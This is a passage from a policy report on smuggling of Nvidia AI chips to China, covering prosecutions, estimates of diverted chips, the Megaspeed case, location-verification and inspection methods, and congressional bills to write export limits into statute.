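Front companies hide the real buyer. A new company in Malaysia with a local director and no declared parent can pass BIS's ownership test on paper even if a Chinese company supplies the money. In one Florida case, prosecutors allege that the defendants bought chips through a firm that was named like an estate agency but had never dealt in property.

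Buyers also lie about who will use the chips and where. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about this, in deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A fraud charge doesn't depend on American export law, so a country without its own chip controls can still prosecute buyers who lie to suppliers.

Smugglers can use several of these methods in one deal. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect, because people underestimate how much harder evasion is to detect when smugglers combine tactics. Gregory Allen, of the same Washington think tank, told the House science committee in 2025 that some deals for smuggled H100s had exceeded $100 million, and cited reporting that the trade had moved on to Blackwell chips. Until November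 2026, many Chinese companies didn't need smuggled chips because they could rent computing power abroad.

### What prosecutors have charged

In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration and valued the goods at billions of dollars. The table covers three of the larger or better-documented cases.

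| Case | What prosecutors say moved | Charges | Status at the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly exported between October 2024 and May 2025 | Smuggling and unlawful export | A company and its owner had pleaded guilty; two other men faced charges |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; agents stopped shipments of H100 servers and 50 H200s | Conspiracy to break export law, smuggling, money laundering | Four people under indictment |
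| New York, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia, with at least $510 million of them going on to China in spring 2025 | Conspiracy to break export law, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | Three people under indictment, one of them at large |

The Texas case is the firmest evidence, because the owner admitted the offence. The New York case, which involves three people linked to the large American server maker Super Micro Computer, matters most for judging the size of the trade. Prosecutors did not charge the company. An eight-chip H100 server costs very roughly $300,000, so $510 million would buy about 1,700 servers, or 13,600 chips, and prosecutors say the shipments took only a few weeks. The $2.5 billion covers everything the Southeast Asian company bought, so it is not an estimate of what reached China.

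To convict, prosecutors must prove that a defendant wilfully broke the export rules, and the maximum sentence under the 2018 Act is 20 years. A conviction doesn't recover the chips, and the Chinese buyers rarely face trial because prosecutors can mostly reach only people who live in the United States or travel there.

### Estimates of the total

The main published estimates come from CNAS (2023), CNAS (2025), Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and a trade analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. They cover different periods and do not all count the same thing.

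| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2023 | Hundreds of chips | Up to the low thousands | Judgement, with few known cases |
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Probability model extrapolating from known cases |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Documented cases, plus an allowance for undetected ones |
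| Epoch AI | 2024–25, Malaysia only | More than $3 billion | None given | Comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics |

In 2023, independent entrepreneurs seemed to be doing most of the smuggling. CNAS expected larger and more organised networks as AI became more important to the Chinese state and military. The size of the later American cases supports the prediction of larger networks, but the cases do not show that the Chinese government ran them.

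The highest figure in CNAS's range for chip smuggling in 2024 is more than ten times the lowest. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up 1–40% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a median of 10%, and 1–30% of the capacity for running trained models, with a median of 6%. It warned that its model gives a distribution of possible outcomes, not a total of confirmed cases.

Epoch AI had much more evidence. From indictments and investigative journalism it counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. The total then depends on how much of the trade investigators have found:

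$$\text{total diverted} = \frac{\text{documented amount}}{\text{share of the trade that investigators have found}}$$

If the documented cases include every smuggled chip, the total is about 300,000, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range. If they include 45%, it is about 660,000, Epoch AI's median. If they include only a fifth, it is 1.5 million. Nobody can measure that share directly, which is the main weakness of any estimate built on known cases. The documented count could also be too high, because it includes unproven allegations and missing chips that may not have gone to China.

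An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, and one B200 counts as more than two H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips smuggled in 2025 is therefore smaller than the total in H100-equivalents, which makes the comparison with the CNAS estimate rough. But if both medians are about right, most of the smuggling took place in 2025.

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power would be about a third of all the AI computing power China had. Documented smuggling alone equals about a quarter of what China got from legal imports and its own factories, which implies a legal supply of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. With that legal supply, smuggled chips would make up between a fifth and more than half of the total across Epoch AI's range. The median is about eight times the roughly 80,000 H200s that would match the value of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter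 to October 2026.

The trade analysis instead compares customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A smuggler has good reason to misdescribe the goods when they leave Malaysia but much less on arrival, because Chinese customs does not enforce American rules. The $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 85,000 H100s at the server price used above.

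Some of that gap could have an innocent explanation. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they were sent, so a server that travelled from Malaysia through Hong Kong could appear in only the exporter's or only the importer's figures for trade between the two countries. Customs figures also don't show which chips a server contains. The analysis is most useful as a check on Epoch AI's larger estimate, because it doesn't rely on journalists or prosecutors discovering particular shipments.

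### Megaspeed

Megaspeed became a major Nvidia customer within about two years of its founding in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought around $2 billion of Nvidia's products. That is consistent with the accounts of the group's Malaysian company, Speedmatrix, which show assets of 8.8 billion ringgit ($2.14 billion) at the end of 2024. Nvidia had named Megaspeed an official cloud partner. The Financial Times reported that Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to get that status. It also reported that Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, lent Megaspeed money through Speedmatrix, which pledged its whole business as security. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* gives both reports.

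US officials suspect that Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said its chips were "reportedly popping up illegally" in Chinese data centres, including a project in Shanghai (Hendrix). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* found no report of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026.

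Shipping Megaspeed's chips to China would have needed a licence, but renting them to Chinese customers from Malaysia may have been lawful before November 2026, at least where no restricted company was the data centre's main user. Finding Chinese customers on Megaspeed's network would therefore not prove a crime, though finding its servers in Shanghai would be strong evidence of one.

The Commerce Department says it opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. Jensen Huang testified that he learned of a federal investigation into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. The next month, by the government's account, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean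 police inspected one of its sites and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not known to be related to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed says she left in August.

Accounts differ over what happened next. The Justice Department says it took the lead in the criminal investigation after the inspection. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce agents had worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Democrats on two House committees then asked for records of any contact between Nvidia and the investigators. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the Justice Department's public statement alleged no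 wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

Handing a case to criminal prosecutors is routine, and prosecutors often ask other agencies to hold back to avoid damaging their case. But this does not fully explain why BIS waited so long to blacklist Megaspeed, because BIS can put a company on the Entity List based on risk, without proving that it broke the law.

Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 15 November 2026 that his department had delayed restrictions despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. At a minimum, the department had its own evidence from 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay two days before her letter.

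On 23 November, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies, including Apex, on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred.

The timing of the blacklisting had much to do with politics. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials suspected Alice Huang, who had a close personal relationship with Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the accusation groundless, and the Attorney General said investigators had reached no conclusion. The investigation of Megaspeed's chips was about two years old by then, but the blacklisting came less than four weeks after the story.

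Chris McGuire, who formerly worked on export controls at the National Security Council, thinks the listing will achieve nothing. According to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), he objects that BIS did not apply a special foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed, so chips made abroad could still reach it. He may be overstating the gap, because BIS's general rule for advanced chips already covers foreign-made ones, and exporting them to the three countries where the listed companies are based now requires a licence. The omission would matter more for less advanced foreign-made goods that fall outside the general rule.

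### What Huang told the Senate

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He was answering the committee's chairman, Tim Scott. Huang said the supply chain between Nvidia and the final customer had several "sources of leakages" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

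The admission is credible because it went against his interests, and a year earlier he had said Nvidia had found no diversion. But he gave no figures, named no smuggler and said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. He was also the only witness, so no investigator was there to confirm or dispute his account. His admission supports the claim that smuggling happens but does not show how much.

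Huang also argued that no company could stop smuggling alone, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He is probably right, since Nvidia can't search a warehouse or prosecute a distributor. The argument also suits Nvidia, because it shifts part of the responsibility onto the government. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, blamed the company more directly, saying after he heard Nvidia's general counsel in private that its controls had probably been those of a video game chip maker.

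The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas about possible smuggling, some of them months old. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told reporters that Nvidia was cooperating and was not a target.

### Barred universities buying inside China

Chinese public bodies publish notices of what they buy, which provide further evidence. Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026, including one for Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military aircraft and missile research and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October the university bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*.

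That is about $61,500 a chip, twice the $30,000 or so that a licensed H200 seems to cost. Some of the difference may be taxes and other equipment, and some is probably because H200s were hard to get in China. Shenzhen University paid only about $36,000 each for three H100s in September.

Renting was far cheaper. In January Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school awarded a 441,700-yuan contract for seven months' use of a server with eight H200s, or about 10.8 yuan ($1.50) per chip-hour. At that rate, the money spent on two chips in October would have rented two for more than four and a half years.

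No Chinese company had received an H200 under the new American licences by May, so the H200s the school rented in January must have reached China some other way or been in a data centre abroad. BIS's user conditions on licensed H200s could not have prevented this. The university bought its two chips after licensed deliveries had begun, so they might have come from a lawful shipment that somebody resold. The records contain little information about where any of the chips came from.

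Reuters itemised purchases of only about 20 chips, against Epoch AI's figure of hundreds of thousands, so the purchases reveal little about the total. They show that a university on the Entity List could advertise for restricted chips and find a willing domestic supplier. A secret military laboratory or a large internet company would not have to publish such purchases. Reuters also relied only on the notices, and a contract award does not prove that the supplier delivered the chips.

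### How much BIS can check

BIS had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad in 2025, and only one covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The officers visit foreign buyers to check that controlled goods are at the locations listed in the paperwork. BIS made somewhat more than a thousand of these checks a year worldwide, on everything from aircraft parts to machine tools. In China, its officers cannot make a visit without the commerce ministry's cooperation.

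According to CNAS, about 300,000 H200 chips had gone to customers outside the United States by the end of 2025. That is enough to fill 37,500 eight-chip servers, so a dozen officers would each have more than 3,000 to check. Officers can find a fraud without counting every server, but they have to reach the right site, and the H200 is only one of many models.

BIS relies on exporters to do most of the screening and on penalties to make them careful. In its joint statement on Megaspeed, the government claims an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration. That figure covers all export control cases, so a few large settlements could account for much of it. It does not measure how many chips BIS stopped.

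Some gaps in enforcement came from policy rather than a shortage of officers. BIS added no organisations to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

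CSIS proposes making the companies that handle the chips do more of the enforcement work. The government would certify distributors and require them to use approved shippers, which would report to BIS and use digital waybills that are harder to forge. Distributors would have more reason to question implausible orders, because they could lose their certificates. The scheme would be less able to catch a data centre in Johor that resold its chips two years later, because the approved shipper would no longer be involved.

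## Checking where chips are and who is using them

BIS knows how many H200s it has licensed for China, but it knows much less about where exported chips are now. To check whether buyers are keeping to a limit, inspectors have to count the chips, locate them and identify their users. They mainly need the count to enforce the cap on H200 sales, the location to enforce the ban on shipping B200s to China, and the users' identities to enforce the 12 million TPP threshold for rentals.

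Licences and customs filings record what sellers shipped but don't show which chips remain on a site years later. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips would end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Without one, an inspector who counts 900 chips in a data centre can't easily tell whether there should be 1,000.

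### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location verification by delay relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the time taken sets a maximum distance. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the formula:

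$$D = T \times 200$$

D is the distance in kilometres and T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, which is half the round-trip time. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that its owner registered in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, so T is 2 and the chip is at most 400 km from Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a signal would need almost 20 milliseconds to get there and back through fibre. The chip is therefore not in China, but it could be in Johor instead of Kuala Lumpur. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area.

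Most errors make a chip look further away than it is. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds, which the formula converts to 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are that far apart, so a measurement like this can't rule out any location.

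A separate paper, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven professors, proposes a design that deals with slow connections by sending about 20 messages and using the fastest reply. Its landmarks also time messages to one another to measure how delay relates to distance on real networks. The paper cites a European test with 80 landmarks in which the median error was under 100 km. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Gdansk in Poland from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, about 100 km away.

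Smugglers can also exploit a system calibrated to real networks. Suppose messages usually cover 100 km per millisecond, and a smuggler in Hainan leases a direct fibre line to Singapore. The round trip takes 20 milliseconds, or 10 each way, so the system estimates a distance of 1,000 km, half the true figure, and wrongly rules out China. Assuming 200 km per millisecond avoids this mistake for fibre, and assuming 300, the speed of light in a vacuum, avoids it for radio and satellite links too. But at 300, IAPS expected that chips in permitted locations would fail the check quite often, perhaps more than half the time. Landmarks closer to the chips would reduce these failures.

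### Ways to cheat the check

Leasing fibre costs little compared with buying the chips. IAPS estimated that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, while 1,000 H200s cost about $30 million. A smuggler can also delay replies, which widens the area where the chip might be until it includes the registered address. The simplest defence is to treat any chip that replies too slowly as unverified. Hackers who take over landmarks can falsify the response times directly. In one experiment cited by IAPS, manipulating a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km.

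Even a perfectly accurate timing check would fail if a smuggler stole the chip's key, because the smuggler could send the chip to Shenzhen and leave another machine in Kuala Lumpur to sign the replies. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key, and they propose identifying each chip by traits of its hardware instead. Their method was up to 100% accurate, but only in small-scale tests.

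The check also works only on chips that are switched on and connected to the network, and a smuggler can use a firewall to stop a chip from replying. A missing reply is therefore a clue to smuggling, but chips that are in storage, broken or retired don't reply either.

Researchers disagree about how close the method is to use. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high and think companies could introduce it in about a year, though they say their ratings rest on judgement rather than testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it relatively imprecise and puts it two to four years away. The method has worked in prototypes on H100s, but the prototypes did not have to withstand smugglers with money and time.

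### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a maintenance tool. A data centre operator installs a small program on each server. The program reads the processors' temperature, power use, workload and errors, and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator sees the results on a dashboard. Nvidia publishes the program's code so that customers can check what it collects.

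On Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, the tool also collects signed evidence that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. Nvidia does not support this for Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, so their inventory depends on data from the operator's own servers. Both models were involved in the Texas smuggling case, and BIS licensed the H200 for China. Nvidia could probably add support for Hopper chips, since the prototypes worked on H100s.

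The public documents describe little that would prove a chip's location. According to Nvidia's manual page *Inventory*, the operator enrols each machine, and the program passes along a site label. A machine without a label appears as "Unassigned". An operator could label a server in Shenzhen "Johor". Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is also developing a check based on communication delays to its own servers, but TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not said how it will verify location during audits.

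Customers can uninstall the program using instructions from Nvidia (2026), or run it in an offline mode that saves the data to local files. The program can only read data, so removing it does not stop the chips from working. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that the program would do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to use it.

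Nvidia has since made enrolment in the tool a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips. The programme of 30 November extends the requirement to all neoclouds based outside the United States. But operators still enrol their own servers, so one with 1,000 servers could enrol 900 and sell the rest.

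It is also unclear how much of the data Nvidia sees. The data goes to its cloud, but in 2025 Nvidia described it as "customer managed", and Tom's Hardware reports that the company does not automatically receive every customer's location data. BIS would see the records when it audits a customer.

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to Hindustan Times. Even at $50,000 each, 100,000 chips would be worth $5 billion, about 4% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Some are presumably in the United States, since Lambda, an American neocloud, was an early customer. The figure is therefore weak evidence of coverage in the places where diversion is most likely.

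### Physical inspection

An inspector on site can match serial numbers against the records and check that the machines are running. Avellar and Grunewald rate this highly effective but expensive, and suggest saving it for risky exports. Inspections can still fail. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers after the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. Switching on a few machines and having them sign a message would expose such dummies.

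Video tours are cheaper than in-person visits. An auditor can tell staff which rack to open or ask them to hold up a code, so that they can't play a recording. Software that fakes live video makes these checks less reliable, so Avellar and Grunewald rate video tours lower than visits.

They also suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy. If a share *m* of the chips is missing and BIS asks for *n* of them, its chance of picking at least one missing chip is about

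$$1 - (1 - m)^n$$

If a tenth of the chips are gone, a request for 20 chosen at random has an 88% chance of revealing it. If only one in a hundred is gone, the chance falls to 18%. Random requests are therefore much better at catching an operator that has sold off a large part of its stock than one that has lost a few chips. The deadline for answering a request has to be short, because a courier could bring a chip back from China in a few days.

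Inspectors can check only the places they know about. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where nuclear inspectors concentrated on individual facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. Similarly, a visit to a Malaysian data centre can show that chips are missing, but not which warehouse in Shenzhen holds them.

### Finding a hidden user

A Shenzhen company could set up an animation studio in Singapore with a nominal local owner and have the studio rent 1,000 H100s in Johor. Every chip would be genuine, switched on and in its registered place. The chips would pass the delay check, Fleet Intelligence would show a healthy data centre, and an inspector would find every server. The operator would not knowingly be breaking any law, because its contract would be with a Singapore company. The design based on the professors' interviews leaves this case out of scope.

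Only records about the customer can show that a studio is a front for another buyer. Avellar and Grunewald propose that in high-risk cases sellers collect the names of owners and directors and screen them with software that searches corporate filings. The software can't find owners who don't appear in the filings. Cloud companies could also compare a customer's business with its computing bill, and question a ten-person studio that keeps 1,000 H100s running constantly. Avellar and Grunewald rate this comparison as only weakly effective on its own, and a careful buyer can get around it by taking over a firm whose business needs that much computing.

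Auditors could also check how much computing each customer has done by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed used and the running time. This would fill a gap in BIS's rental threshold, which measures only speed. A customer that runs 700 H100s at 40% of peak for a year stays below the threshold but does about 9 × 10^24 operations.

A customer that splits its rentals among several cloud companies could stay under BIS's threshold at each, and no single company's records would show its total use. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud, which could expose such a customer.

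| Leak | Delay check | Fleet Intelligence, as documented | Physical inspection | Customer records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator ships installed chips to China | Catches it if the chips still reply | Shows enrolled machines going silent | Catches it, unless dummies fool the inspector | Misses it |
| Chips vanish before installation | Shows only that they never replied | Misses it | Catches it if the inspector knows how many to expect | Misses it |
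| Known Chinese customer rents too much | Misses it | May show heavy use, not who is behind it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Hidden user rents through a front company | Misses it | May show odd usage | Misses it | Catches careless fronts |

Better location checks would also make renting through a front company more attractive, because smuggling the chips would be harder.

### Objections to tracking

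The privacy objection is stronger against Fleet Intelligence than against a simple delay check. IAPS says its scheme would let owners prove roughly where their chips are, without letting anyone monitor them at will. A regulator would learn, for example, that a chip is somewhere near Kuala Lumpur. Fleet Intelligence also records how hard each processor is working, which is commercially sensitive, and Nvidia runs its own cloud business. Publishing the software's code lets customers see what data leaves their servers but doesn't limit what Nvidia does with that data.

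Industry's main technical complaint is that location verification is untested. According to CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, trade associations argued in a letter that it needs years of review. The fund replies that Nvidia has called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop", and that a software update would add no new hardware weaknesses. Security is a harder question than feasibility, because owners would have to let outside messages through their firewalls, and a flaw in the new software could give attackers a way in.

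A check that can also disable chips is more dangerous, because an error or a hacker could shut down an honest data centre. If the check only reports, the same failure would cause an unnecessary investigation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that restrict their own operation in prohibited places. The design based on the professors' interviews recommends slowing or disabling chips only after thorough testing, and flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

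In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia says its processors have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. This is consistent with Fleet Intelligence, which is software that customers install, but it may not reassure a buyer who expects Congress to demand more, as the proposed Chip Security Act would. A location check on a licensed H200 in Shenzhen would reveal little that the licence does not already state. Features that could disable the chip would be a far more serious worry, and would give Beijing another argument for Chinese chips.

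The direct costs are small. Fleet Intelligence is free, and Nvidia says its program uses less than 1% of a server's main processor. IAPS estimated that a basic delay system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks alone, which is still tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue. Buyers would also bear the cost of inspections, extra paperwork and chips taken out of service for checks.

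Supporters of location verification answer that buyers would gain more than they lose. Burga told Semiconductor Engineering, in *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, that with verification "you can have your cake and eat it too", and IAPS argues that it could reduce the need for broad bans and licence requirements. A Malaysian data centre would benefit only if BIS gave it easier licences in return for accepting the checks.

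## Writing the limits into statute

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to add three export control bills to the annual defence authorisation bill, shortly before Jensen Huang testified to the committee, according to Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg. One would make tracking or inventory checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. Until now Congress has left nearly all of these choices to BIS, which can remove its own limits as easily as it sets them.

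### What a statute adds and what it costs

The administration reversed itself on the H20 within three months. Repealing a statute is harder, because it takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and usually the support of 60 of the 100 senators to hold a vote in the Senate. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, describes the bills as creating law that a future president "could not trade away over dinner".

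Congress can also settle what BIS has the power to regulate, which matters most for rented computing power, and it can ban some sales even if BIS would allow them. The 2018 Act already allows prison sentences of up to 20 years, but only for breaking the rules in force at the time. If BIS dropped its licence requirement for B200s, selling them to Alibaba would no longer be a crime unless Congress had banned the sale.

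A president can still decline to enforce a statute. A law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it took effect in January 2025, and President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for about a year. Companies that rely on non-enforcement take a risk, because a later administration can usually prosecute violations for up to five years. But if BIS licensed a chip that Congress had banned, it would be hard for anyone to sue. The AI OVERWATCH Act would become part of the 2018 Act, which exempts export controls from the ordinary procedure for challenging agencies in court, and the Chip Security Act adopts the same exemption.

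The main drawback of a statute is that Congress is slow to correct its mistakes. In 1998, worried about technology reaching China, it classed commercial satellites as weapons and moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department. American satellite makers complained that they were losing sales to European rivals, but Congress did not let the president reverse the change until January 2013.

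Writing a limit into statute also opens it to bargaining. Lawmakers raised the initial limit on Chinese ownership from 15% to 20% in a bill that builds on a Commerce Department rule and would keep Chinese cars off American roads until 2042. Business Today's *US lawmakers move to block Chinese automakers from roads until 2042* explains that the lower limit could have shut out Mercedes-Benz, whose Chinese investors own just under 20%.

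### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced this bill ten days after Trump cleared the H200 for China. His committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. In June he offered a fuller version as an amendment to the House defence bill. The amendment, published by the House Rules Committee as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), divides data-centre chips into two classes for sales to companies based in or owned from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba.

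| Class | Chips in it | What BIS must do |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | TPP of 21,000 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of at least 21; or any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceeds much lower thresholds, such as a TPP of 4,800 | Refuse every licence |
| Covered | Other chips in entry 3A090, and chips with fast memory or fast links to other chips | Notify two committees of Congress 30 days before approving a licence |

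The B200 is restricted because of its TPP. The H200 is not, because it is older and its density is about 19. A new chip exactly as fast as the H200 would be banned, so Nvidia could not design another model for China just under the 21,000 line. The H20 is too slow to meet any of the TPP tests, but its memory bandwidth is nearly three times the 1,400 gigabytes a second that makes a chip "covered". Exporting a successor with the same speed and memory would therefore require only notice to Congress. Nvidia could still design chips that avoid the ban, but only ones that are slow at arithmetic.

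The 30-day notice would include the application, the proposed licence, the number of chips and the buyer's name. BIS would also have to certify that the US government has "no information indicating" that the buyer supports or will support the Chinese military, intelligence services or surveillance. An official could hardly sign that certificate for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or BYD, which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. By May, BIS had approved about 272,000 chips for those four, 31% of the total. No outsider could force BIS to certify honestly, but the committees would receive the analysis behind each certificate and could question the official who signed it.

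The bill would end every existing licence for these buyers on the day it became law, including those for the hundreds of thousands of approved chips that have not shipped. BIS would have to refuse each new application within one business day until two weeks after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. The June text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the secretary could end the refusals quickly or let them continue for years.

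BIS could not change the thresholds until two years after the strategy arrived. After that, it would need a majority vote of an interagency committee, a finding that the change would not harm national security, and 30 days' consultation with Congress. The freeze applies only to the bill's own definitions, so BIS could still impose stricter rules under its existing powers, but loosening the ban would be harder. If Chinese factories began mass-producing chips with a TPP above 21,000, the ban would deny China little while American sellers lost a market, and BIS could not loosen it before the two years were up.

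The bill would also let "trusted" American cloud companies send chips they own to most other countries without a licence, if they met security standards and kept most of their computing power in the United States.

The Senate's version seems narrower. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, described an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips and a requirement to send Congress certificates before BIS licenses weaker ones (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). His summary does not mention a power to block licences. Lau and colleagues describe an updated November draft that would permanently ban the most advanced chips, along with remote access to them. In December Eastland reported a ban of at least 18 months, with provisions against remote access, and did not mention the 30-day block either.

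A ban that began at the end of December 2026 and lasted only 18 months would expire in mid-2028, while Trump was still president. It would stop him from changing the policy until then but would not bind his successor.

### How Congress would block a licence

The block copies the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which gives Congress advance notice of large weapons sales. Suppose BIS notifies the committees on 1 March 2027 that it wants to license 75,000 H200s for a Chinese buyer. It could issue the licence on 31 March. To stop it, both chambers of Congress would have to pass a joint resolution and either get the president's signature or override a veto before then.

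The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the resolution. If it reached him after about 17 March, he could hold it until 30 March and leave Congress only hours to respond. In practice, the House and Senate would have a little over two weeks to study the sale, write the resolution and pass it. The June text extends the 30 days to 60 for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer break.

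Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in November 2026. If they all voted for an override in the new Congress, they would still need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

Even getting to an initial vote could be difficult. The original bill, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), adopted the fast procedure that the Senate uses for arms sales, which lets supporters force a vote. The June text's clause on joint resolutions omits that procedure, so opponents could use up most of the window by refusing to end debate.

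*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, none of which blocked a sale. Congress came closest in 1986, when it passed a resolution against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed it, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him, 66 to 34. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them all and the Senate fell far short of an override.

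An informal custom gives Congress more influence. The State Department shows the committees a planned sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, and if a senior member objects, it generally waits and negotiates. No law requires it to wait, and in February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite an objection. Khawam doubts the custom would develop for chips, because the bill's purpose is to restrain an administration that disagrees with it.

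Advance notice would be useful even if Congress never blocked a licence. The public saw the records of BIS's chip approvals for China only in November 2026, more than six months after BIS granted them. Under the bill, the committees would have received each proposed approval a month before it took effect, in time to hold a hearing or embarrass the department into asking for tougher conditions.

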